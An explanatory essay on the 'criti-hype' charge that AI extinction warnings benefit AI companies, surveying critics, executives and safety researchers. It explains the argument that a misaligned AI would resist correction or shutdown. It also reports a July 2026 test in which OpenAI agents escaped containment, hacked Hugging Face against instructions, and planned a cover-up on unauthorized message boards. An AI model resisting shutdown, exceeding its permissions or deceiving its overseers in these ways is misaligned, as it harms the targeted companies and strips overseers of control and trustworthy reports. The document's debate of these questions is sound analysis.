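# Criti-hype: the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe serve the AI industry

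## The people and companies in the dispute

The heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies say publicly that the technology they build and sell could end humanity. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", one of several such remarks in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*. When Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, registered in autumn 2026 to sell shares to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

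The executives explain their warnings by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI in any case, so it had better be somebody careful, and that careful people talk about dangers while there is still time to avoid them. Anthropic's founders said in a letter to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers" (quoted in Mint, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). On the day the shares began trading, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic discusses the risks "not because we think they are inevitable, but because we think they are avoidable", according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

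Critics say people warn of extinction because it is good for business. They argue that the warnings make the product sound very powerful, invite rules that only large firms can afford to follow, and draw attention away from harm that AI already does. But a person can believe a warning and also profit from it. Some of the people who warn run AI companies, some work for them, and some want them shut down, so a charge that is true of one may not be true of another.

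### What the warning is about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen even if humans survived, for example if they never again decided anything important. A disaster that killed millions would not count if the world recovered.

The main argument that AI poses such a risk begins with how modern AI systems are made. Developers train a system by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its outputs score well on some measure, and a system can score well without having the aims its developers had in mind. That matters little while the system is weak, but it would matter much more if developers built superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at planning, persuasion, science and programming. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that keeps running and holds resources, so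 a system with a goal nobody intended would have reason to resist correction. If it also outmatched its developers, they could not take back control. Researchers call the work of making a system's goals match the ones people intend "alignment", and the worry is that developers will build systems this capable before they know how to align them.

People dispute every step of this argument. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes the step about resistance, arguing that superintelligent machines will have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation. Defenders reply that even without such a desire, a system would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not pursue any goal once it was off. The disagreement is partly about whether future systems will pursue goals this persistently, which no one can settle by definition.

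There are other routes to disaster, which public discussion tends to conflate. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, distinguished three: people who use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and evade shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than humans can follow. The first requires only a capable tool and a malicious user, without any unintended goals in the AI.

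Insiders call a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe their "p(doom)", for "probability of doom". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, has given a p(doom) as high as 20%. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could happen without everyone dying, so these estimates do not all measure the same event. Nor are they calculated from past cases, because there are none. People inside a laboratory may say 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain, while outsiders hear it as they would a 10% chance that an aeroplane will crash.

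### The groups

The worry about AI catastrophe developed outside the industry. It began in the rationalist community, a loose and mostly online circle interested in how to reason well, which gathered around the website LessWrong. The self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley. The worry also took hold in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good with their money and careers. The two communities overlapped at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His staff shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and a further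 $7.7 million in 2020.

MIRI now holds that extinction is the default outcome and that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. It would be strange to accuse such an organisation of deliberately promoting the industry. But a warning can help a company even when its author wants that company closed, and some versions of the charge require only that warnings have this effect.

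Many academic researchers share the concern, though usually with less confidence than MIRI. The best known are Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Academia and industry overlap here. Hinton spent ten years as one of Google's AI leaders, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted in 2024.

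The dispute also involves safety staff inside the companies, who test models for dangerous abilities and study alignment. In September 2026, after a colleague's resignation post drew a huge audience, Evan Hubinger, who leads such a team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that same month, wrote that without better alignment "I expect we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence. The views of such staff are awkward for everyone in the dispute because they are, or were, paid by the companies whose plans alarm them.

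Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "AI-safety advocates" here means people, inside and outside these companies, who argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that preventing it deserves priority.

Two groups oppose the advocates but have little else in common. One consists of AI-ethics critics, who study how AI affects people now. A leading example is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. Its researchers write about biased algorithms, badly paid labour, data taken without consent and the energy that computing consumes. They attribute these harms to the choices of people and corporations, and they distrust accounts that blame the technology itself. Much of the charge that warnings of catastrophe serve the industry comes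 from these critics, who have no fondness for the industry. Some people who stress present harms are less combative. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford, uses the phrase "catastrophic risks to society" broadly enough to include misinformation, bias, lost privacy and disruption at work.

The other group consists of industry figures who think the fear is mistaken and harmful. The investor Marc Andreessen is its loudest member. He champions "effective accelerationism", a play on "effective altruism", whose followers want AI built faster and without limits. LeCun is also in this group, although his objections are more technical. Andreessen argues against the fear of extinction, though one would expect a technology investor to spread it if it were plainly good for sales. He and the people he calls "doomers" both believe that AI is immensely powerful. Scott Rosenberg, an editor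 at Axios, called that shared belief self-serving because it puts the work of both camps at the centre of the universe.

### From a small institute to ChatGPT

The organisations arrived in this order:

- **2000.** Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, MIRI's forerunner. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the day as 27 July. The institute takes its present name in 2013.
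- **2010.** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London. Google buys it in 2014.
- **2014.** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, the book that carries the argument about unintended goals to a wide readership.
- **2015.** Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory.
- **2021.** Amodei and other former OpenAI employees found Anthropic. It begins selling access to Claude in early 2023.
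- **2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November, and AI becomes a mass-market product.

MIRI is the oldest organisation on this list. By its own account, its founders wanted to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans, and Yudkowsky only later came to think that such AI might be deadly. By 2005 the institute was working on the risks. The fear of AI with unintended goals is therefore well over a decade older than the first chatbot that anyone could use it to sell. That counts against the idea that marketing departments invented the fear, but it doesn't show how companies have used it since.

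### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that became the central document in the dispute. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

Over 350 people initially signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, executives from Microsoft and Google, and the researchers Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and it noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Other signatories, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the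 climate writer Bill McKibben, had no obvious stake in selling AI.

The May statement did not commit its signatories to any action. An open letter of March 2023 from another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. No such pause followed. A chief executive could sign the May statement and carry on training models, which is one reason sceptics gave the signatures little weight. In a preamble, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described it as a "coming out" for people in the industry who had worried in private. A list of demands would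 presumably have put off many of the signatories.

Reactions split at once. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and said his government was looking at it "very carefully". Critics responded the day it came out. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, and added that hypothetical dangers distract the public and regulators from concrete ones. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories were essentially saying "hold me back!", which he called a form of bluffing, and he suspected companies of trying to increase their control of the industry.

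Hendrycks answered the complaint about distraction by saying that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms, and just as reckless to ignore them. He said less about hype, at least in that exchange. Rushkoff conceded more than his essay suggests. "They mean well. Most of them," he wrote in an email to Popular Science. He thus accuses the signatories of bluffing for advantage while granting that most are sincere, and it takes some explaining how both could be true.

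### The size of the business

Much more money is at stake now. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). Whether that is a record depends on how the shares are counted, since A News put the sale by SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, at $86.25 billion including additional shares. At the end of the first day's trading, investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, ABC News reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times its revenue for the same months of 2025.

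Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated from the spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that they would invest $720 billion to $740 billion of capital in 2026, much of it in the data centres and chips that run AI. With sums this large, even a slight influence of doom talk on investors would matter, since one per cent of Anthropic's first-day value is $17.5 billion.

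## What criti-hype means, and the argument built on it

Critics of the extinction warnings often call them "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, first used the word to complain about other critics. His *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) applied it to "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". By hype he meant the dramatic claims that entrepreneurs and publicists make for new products.

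Such people predict that a technology will soon transform society. Vinsel wanted critics to ask whether it would. He thought too many critics accepted the prediction and merely described the transformation as a calamity, as if they had taken start-ups' press releases and covered them "with hellscapes". He had in mind writing about self-driving cars, genetic engineering and cryptocurrency as well as AI.

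His best-known examples concern advertising. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argued that companies such as Google and Facebook use the data they collect to predict and steer what people do. In the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), former employees of social media companies describe how their products manipulate users. Vinsel objected that both works uncritically accept the companies' claim to advertisers that they can change people's behaviour to order. An advertiser who believes the film has good reason to buy more advertisements. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow adopted the term, and he mocks the supposed power as a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors, as Belshaw recounts in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*.

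Vinsel took a related notion, "wishful worries", from the historian David Brock. These are worries about problems it would be nice to have, and they draw attention away from the miseries people actually suffer. Agonising over whether parents should design clever babies is a wishful worry, because nobody can yet design one, and it flatters the laboratories that hope to.

Vinsel also thought that critics benefited from criti-hype, because funders pay academics to study the social effects of one "emerging technology" after another. He returned to the point in 2024. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he faulted progressive academics for denouncing the harms of technology in public and then studying inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. So he was complaining largely about the critics' self-interest, although the companies got free advertising. In the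 dispute about AI, however, people use "criti-hype" mostly to accuse the companies.

### How the word moved to AI

LeCun helped spread the term. In February 2023, while he was at Meta, he praised Vinsel's essay on Twitter and explained criti-hype as work that magnifies the "imagined dangers" of a new technology, adding the word "imagined" himself.

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter the following month. The signatories called for a pause and asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. More than 1,000 people had signed by the time two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, replied with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in AI Snake Oil.

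Narayanan and Kapoor answered each of these fears with a present harm. The signatories feared machine-made propaganda, but Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to people who trust wrong answers. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. They answered the fear that all jobs would disappear by citing the artists whose work companies had used without payment, and the workers who had filtered toxic text for ChatGPT at under $2 an hour. They answered the fear of losing civilisation by citing insecure software.

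Narayanan and Kapoor used the word "criti-hype" for the passage about jobs. The signatories had cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 to show that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Narayanan and Kapoor answered that one can learn little about a model's usefulness at work from its scores on exams designed for people. This fits Vinsel's pattern almost exactly, since the signatories had taken a company's claims about its own product and presented them as a threat. Narayanan and Kapoor said this made companies look like creators of "otherworldly tools".

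The criti-hype charge fits the fear of losing control less well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that this fear has a long history, and they trace it to science fiction, not sales material. It is also strange to call a letter promotion when it asks companies to stop making their next product. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a pause would do nothing about the models already on sale, and that containment would fail anyway because the know-how had spread and costs were falling. Someone who feared AI as much as the signatories did could accept these objections to the remedy.

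Others quickly joined in. New Lines Magazine published *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* within weeks of the letter. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, complained that the letter distracted from enforcing existing law and that companies were overselling their products. Vinsel had used AI Now as one of his examples of criti-hype two years earlier. On a Vice podcast, Vinsel discussed AI that kills everyone, and the host admitted that Vice's technology desk was often fond of criti-hype.

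### Boosters and doomers

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are the most forceful proponents of this argument. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) argues that boosters, who promise that AI will save the world, and doomers, who fear it will destroy the world, both assume that the industry is building something with the powers of a mind. Bender and Hanna reject that assumption. According to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), they regard a language model as elaborate autocomplete that pieces together likely sequences of words without understanding them. If they are right, the two camps are arguing about something that doesn't exist, and their argument is good publicity for anyone who claims to be building it.

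Narayanan and Kapoor hold a milder view. They wrote in 2025 that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as "akin to a separate species", whereas they think of it as a normal technology, like electricity (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Electricity changed nearly everything, so one can reject the idea that AI is like a separate species without thinking AI is trivial.

The camps do share a belief about what AI can do, but people who agree on that may want opposite things done about it, just as an arms manufacturer and a pacifist may agree that a bomb works. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on AI as an existential threat. Their podcast episode was titled *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, and its notes describe his "descent into doomerism". By September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill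 to ban superintelligent AI permanently and halt advanced AI research temporarily. It is hard to see Sanders as a booster, even if he and the boosters believe the same thing about AI. The criti-hype charge therefore depends on whether that belief is false, which is why Bender and Hanna spend so much effort trying to show that it is.

### Newport's dilemma

In a June 2026 New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport called the companies' own warnings "doom trolling." He defined the term as solemnly describing the harms one's models will cause while acting helpless to do anything about them.

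Newport was responding to Anthropic's report *When AI Builds Itself*, which raised the possibility that AI systems would design their own successors and that humans would lose control of them. Many readers took the report as a call for a worldwide pause, but Newport noted that Anthropic favoured slowing down only "if it were possible", and not while less cautious rivals kept going. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it.

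Newport then offers two options, both of which he calls monstrous. If the companies believe what they say, they must stop work immediately and use all their resources to make others stop. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people for gain, perhaps to make their technology look more powerful before selling shares, to attract engineers who share the fear, or to obtain rules that hold back competitors.

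This has force as a moral complaint, but it gives no reason to disbelieve the warnings. If the companies believe the warnings, they may also be right, and people behaving monstrously would then be endangering the public. To dismiss the danger, Newport needs the further claims he makes elsewhere, that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, that they may be impossible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough.

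The dilemma also leaves out people who believe the warning and carry on. One reader of Newport's own summary, *Dear AI Companies*, pointed to the fossil-fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew that their business posed grave risks and continued because it was profitable. Those companies hid the danger, however, and greed alone does not explain why AI executives advertise it. The executives say they continue because somebody less careful would otherwise build the same thing. Newport replies that another person's possible wrongdoing gives nobody a right to do likewise, and that American biotechnology firms in the 1990s did not rush to clone humans before China could. His answer may show that the executives reason badly, but they could still be sincere.

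Newport half concedes this himself. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), a television interview a few days after the essay, he listed the same commercial motives and said he did not know which mattered most. He gave more weight to the culture of Silicon Valley than to any of these, because he thinks such talk is normal there and "quasi-religious". People who repeat what everyone around them believes are not the cynics of his second option. He had also noticed that executives stopped predicting the end of office work at about the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about selling shares, and then turned to self-improving AI. But he called the pattern erratic and doubted that there was a grand plan behind it.

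### Seymour's sincere alarmists

The British socialist writer Richard Seymour makes the charge while accepting that people who give such warnings can be sincere. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted Hubinger's remarks about extinction. On X, Seymour had called AI risk a "PR game" that technology executives had played for over a decade. His Jacobin essay a few days later, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), is more careful, and in it he says he does not doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith.

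He thinks sincere fear serves the companies anyway. It supports the executives' case that careful people must build AI before reckless ones do, and the careful people will need enormous sums. "The risk is the justification," he writes. A bigger danger gives investors and governments more reason to back the careful company. Seymour points out that such fear was part of the case for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind. This explains how somebody can fear a technology and still work overtime on it, which puzzles many people.

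Seymour argues separately that the fear is mistaken. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict its outputs, but the "goal" is only their name for a regularity they have observed. In his view, people who fear AI treat that regularity as a cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

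He is right that a pattern seen in tests may not persist elsewhere. But his objection has the same answer as LeCun's about self-preservation, because the argument for the risk doesn't assume that the system has an inner life. A chess program has no inner life, yet it protects its king because losing the king loses the game. Whether AI systems will pursue results as persistently in unfamiliar situations is a question about behaviour that researchers can test.

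### What criti-hype is not

A warning can be criti-hype even if its author believes it. The academics Vinsel criticized presumably believed what they wrote. Showing that Hubinger is honest therefore does not help show that his warning isn't criti-hype.

Ordinary hype boasts about a technology without warning of its dangers. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's essay, describes his response to OpenAI's claim that thousands of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. Seymour objected that OpenAI had built on results by two mathematicians and that the work had not passed scientific review. If he is right, OpenAI's claim was ordinary hype.

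Regulatory capture means that regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage, for instance by backing requirements that only large firms can afford to meet. Public alarm may help them, but lobbyists can shape rules in private without it. Safetywashing means presenting a company or a piece of research as contributing to safety when it does little for safety or mainly makes AI more capable. Unlike criti-hype, which exaggerates the power of the technology, safetywashing exaggerates the virtue of the company, so a company could do it by insisting that its products are harmless. An executive might do all of these in a single speech.

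### Three test cases

Suppose a chief executive asks investors for $10 billion and, in the same month, tells a newspaper that AI might kill everyone. This fits Vinsel's definition of criti-hype awkwardly, though many people would call it the plainest example. Vinsel described critics who depend on sellers' claims, but here the seller is also the critic. "Doom trolling" describes him better. It is also unclear whether investors give him more money because of what he said, as they would have to for his criticism to feed hype under Vinsel's definition.

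Suppose an academic who takes no money from AI companies warns of extinction in a journal that few people read. If she relies on the companies' forecasts of what their next models will do, her work feeds on hype. If she relies on an argument like Bostrom's in 2014, about how any very capable system would behave, it doesn't, because that argument doesn't depend on anyone's sales material. An executive might still quote her to impress an audience, in which case her work would feed hype without feeding on it. Vinsel's definition requires both, so this would not be criti-hype. Critics who use the word for every warning that might help a company ignore the requirement that the warning also feed on hype.

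The charge of criti-hype best fits a claim about jobs rather than extinction, made by a critic of the industry who writes that AI will soon take every job and that capitalism must therefore go. Companies sell AI to employers on the promise that it replaces labour, so the critic is repeating their sales pitch as a warning. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), an interview about Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, described him as urging readers to stop repeating that "AI will take our jobs". According to the LPE Project, employers use the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and harder conditions, and some that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly rehired them or hired gig workers. It adds that the threat works whether or not the employers believed what they said. The critic hates the companies and gets nothing from them,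 but his prediction would still be correct if AI did take every job.

### The charge in premises

The commercial-interest charge is the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe benefit AI companies and that people should discount them for that reason. Its various authors rarely set it out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe implies that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
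2. Developers gain from this impression of power, from the rules that follow from it, or from the attention it draws away from what they are doing now.
3. Developers warn in order to get this gain (the intent claim), or they get it whatever they intend (the effect claim).
4. Advocates outside the companies amplify the impression and so add to the gain.
5. Therefore people should discount the warnings.

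The sales version depends on the first premise and on the part of the second about the impression of power. It also assumes that the power attracts buyers and investors more than the danger puts them off, which would not be true of Ford's trucks. The cases of models held back as too dangerous provide some evidence of how far this assumption holds.

The regulation version of the argument doesn't need most of the first premise, because officials can restrict something without being impressed by it, as they do with asbestos. It needs warnings to influence the rules, and the rules to burden small firms more than large ones. Whether they do burden small firms more depends on what particular laws require.

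The distraction version requires fewer assumptions about AI itself than either of these, since a false alarm about an asteroid could distract people just as well. But it does require that attention is scarce, so that any attention given to extinction is taken from exploited workers or wrongly arrested people, and that developers escape some burden as a result. Whether attention works this way is also an empirical question.

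Critics often make all three versions of the argument in one paragraph, though they are hard to reconcile. In the regulation version, fear leads governments to write rules that large companies want, while in the distraction version it leads them to leave the companies alone. Both could be true if governments wrote rules for future systems and ignored the products already on sale. A critic who argues this should specify which rules those are.

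People disagree most about the third premise. Baker made the intent claim in Popular Science when he called the May 2023 statement hype "disguised" as alarm, since a disguise is deliberate. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* comes closer to the effect claim, arguing that Coxon's posts might be "a genuine outcry for help" but that such talk excites investors. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* offers a variant in which the industry gains from the public's resignation. It argues that alarmists inside the industry want the public to stop asking whether to build AI and to ask only how, and that they may truly believe AI could kill everyone.

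To prove the intent claim, critics would need evidence of what executives say in private, or of conduct that makes sense only if the executives do not believe the warning. They could prove the effect claim just by showing that the warnings bring in money or favourable rules that would not otherwise have come. A large investment that follows a warning does not show this, since Meta also invests heavily in AI even though its leaders did not sign the extinction statement.

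The effect claim is easier to believe than the intent claim, but it supports the conclusion less strongly. Roofers gain when meteorologists forecast a storm, but that is no reason to doubt the forecast. The intent claim is a reason to distrust what the executives say, but not to distrust MIRI, which wants their companies to stop. The fourth premise is that outsiders are useful to the industry, but they can still be right about it.

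### If the feared capability is real

"Hype" already means exaggeration, so calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the technology cannot do what the warning says. The label therefore cannot be used to prove that claim. LeCun's phrase "imagined dangers" shows the assumption clearly. Newport and Seymour avoid this circular reasoning because each argues separately that superintelligence is beyond today's methods or that models have no goals of their own. Their case against the warnings rests on those arguments, and the label only helps to explain why so many people believe something false.

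Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its part in discussing humanity's long-range future. Critics of the industry may distrust Achiam's view because he works for OpenAI, but the complaint could still be fair.

One fix is to define "hype" as a claim that goes beyond the available evidence, whether or not it turns out to be true. A warning made in 2021 could then be criti-hype even if it came true in 2026. This definition makes the term defensible, but anyone who uses it must say what evidence was available when the warning was made, and must reassess when more arrives.

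During a test in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, some 1,200 agents took part, and they planned both the attack and a cover-up on message boards they had set up without permission. In 2021, a prediction of this would have looked like a clear example of criti-hype.

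Seymour answers that engineers had connected the systems to tools and relaxed their restrictions to test them, so the programs did what people had set them up to do. Leigh Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, replies that the agents acted against explicit instructions not to go online. Both descriptions can be accurate, since people chose the conditions and the agents then disobeyed their instructions. That is close to what the advocates had been warning about, and it is hard to reconcile with describing the systems as autocomplete.

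Such an attack is still a long way from human extinction. The Nation itself says that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, but this was her impression, and no one has a way to measure that distance. A critic can therefore accept that AI agents hack companies and still call the prediction of extinction criti-hype. Phillips, writing in Jacobin, concedes that earlier prophecies of doom, from the millennium bug to microscopic black holes, came to nothing, but he points out that the wolf eventually comes in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

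Some left-wing opponents of the industry now object to the whole vocabulary of hype. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, argue that calling AI a bubble or a con, or calling doomerism advertising, is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on. Narayanan and Kapoor applied a more useful test in their reply to the pause letter, which is how far a warning goes beyond abilities that somebody has already demonstrated. They warned that attackers might hijack AI assistants to shut down systems or spread malicious programs across the internet, and considered this a real risk because it required no leap in what the models could do. Since the summer of 2026, some of the old warnings have been much closer to demonstrated abilities.

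## Sneering, and what a speaker's motive can show

Some people reject warnings about AI by sneering, which means ridiculing a person or group without answering their argument. People were sneering at AI-safety advocates well before ChatGPT. Sneering often goes with the charge of commercial interest, because someone who finds a belief ridiculous still has to explain why clever people hold it, and money is a ready explanation.

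### SneerClub and Pivot to AI

SneerClub is an online forum for mocking the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. It began on Reddit as an offshoot of a forum about bad philosophy, where too many posts concerned the same few writers. Its favourite targets were Yudkowsky, whom members call "Big Yud", and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Members mocked fear of superintelligence, but also confident amateur theories about subjects that have experts, long essays that rest on an unexamined first premise, tolerance of racist ideas about intelligence, and the hope of freezing one's brain for later revival. A standing joke described members, most of them nerds themselves, as jocks who beat up nerds.

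In 2023 SneerClub moved to awful.systems, a small independent site that also keeps an archive of the Reddit threads. One regular there is David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator and longtime critic of the rationalists. By October 2024 he was also co-editing a newsletter called Pivot to AI (Stilgherrian, 2024, *The 9pm AI Just Doesn't Work with David Gerard*). On the podcast of the same name, *Pivot to AI*, Gerard presents foolishness from the AI bubble every weekday under the motto "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong". The motto mocks what enthusiasts tell people whose chatbot has failed them. The podcast Stupid Sexy Privacy billed its episode with Gerard as an account of how the AI bubble, like cryptocurrency, is a scam funded by venture capitalists.

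Gerard mainly attacks the claim that AI works, and he dismisses fear of AI because he thinks it doesn't work. In September 2025 he headlined an item "OpenAI fights the evil scheming AI! — which doesn't exist yet". The joke depends on deceptive AI not existing yet, but a safety researcher would reply that people ought to study it before it does.

The commercial-interest charge appears on SneerClub in nearly every form. After the extinction statement of May 2023, a visitor who took the risk seriously asked members about the signatories: *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?* Someone answered that AI safety is to technology companies what greenwashing is to oil companies. Another member asked whether it was a coincidence that doomsaying had gone mainstream just as venture capital dried up. A third replied that it was mostly a coincidence, because ChatGPT had impressed ordinary people and drawn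 attention to everything about AI, including the grifters.

They could not agree about Altman either. One member thought he stayed in the business for the money, and another objected that he held no shares in OpenAI and said he had a god complex. Someone else thought Altman was using the end of the world as a sales pitch, whatever he privately believed. That is a claim about his intent, but it doesn't require him to be lying.

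There was some real argument too. One member objected that a machine could not make itself superintelligent just by thinking hard, because improving anything takes experiments and testing. Another knew the work of at least two signatories and thought they had no reason to exaggerate, since they had no connection with AI safety. Somebody answered that a physics professor's endorsement would not make a perpetual motion machine any more likely to work. One visitor reported being banned for disagreeing. A moderator eventually locked the thread, calling it an example of why "sneerclub is not debate club".

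### "TESCREAL" and "doomer"

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres supplied a more academic label, "TESCREAL", which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements hope to transcend human biology through technology, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argued that the seven share members, funders and a vision of utopia, that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that they drive the race to build AI that can do anything a person can. On this account, people who promise paradise through AI and people who fear extinction from it belong to the same group of movements.

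The overlap is real. Bostrom, for example, was a leading transhumanist long before he wrote *Superintelligence*. But that history can't show whether a system with unintended goals would resist correction. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on it. They point out that engineers test a product against its intended use, which nobody can do for a system that is supposed to do everything. Many AI-safety advocates would agree, but people who use "TESCREAL" as an insult tend to leave this argument out.

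Industry figures prefer the word "doomer". In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) described his theory as a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires, with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried among the funders. Sacks cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt is also scornful, complaining that a documentary called *The AI Doc* "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it" and treating praise from Tristan Harris, of *The Social Dilemma*, as a warning sign. Vinsel had also attacked *The Social Dilemma*, for presenting as true what the industry told its advertisers.

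Sacks reverses the commercial-interest charge by claiming that philanthropists fund the fear and that it harms the industry. If he is right that warnings make the public distrust AI, they are poor advertising to the public, though investors may react differently.

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, accounts on X began accusing people who warn about AI of being part of a paid campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups with an interest in keeping AI unregulated were promoting these attacks. He granted that well-funded groups also spread the warnings and deserve scepticism. Even if both sides are right about each other's funding, that does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

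### The case for ridicule

On 9 September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a chance of human extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, said "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* presents this as typical, arguing that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best and that few ask where the number came from. It also quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed", with industry voices at the centre of the story and critics put in a box for sceptics.

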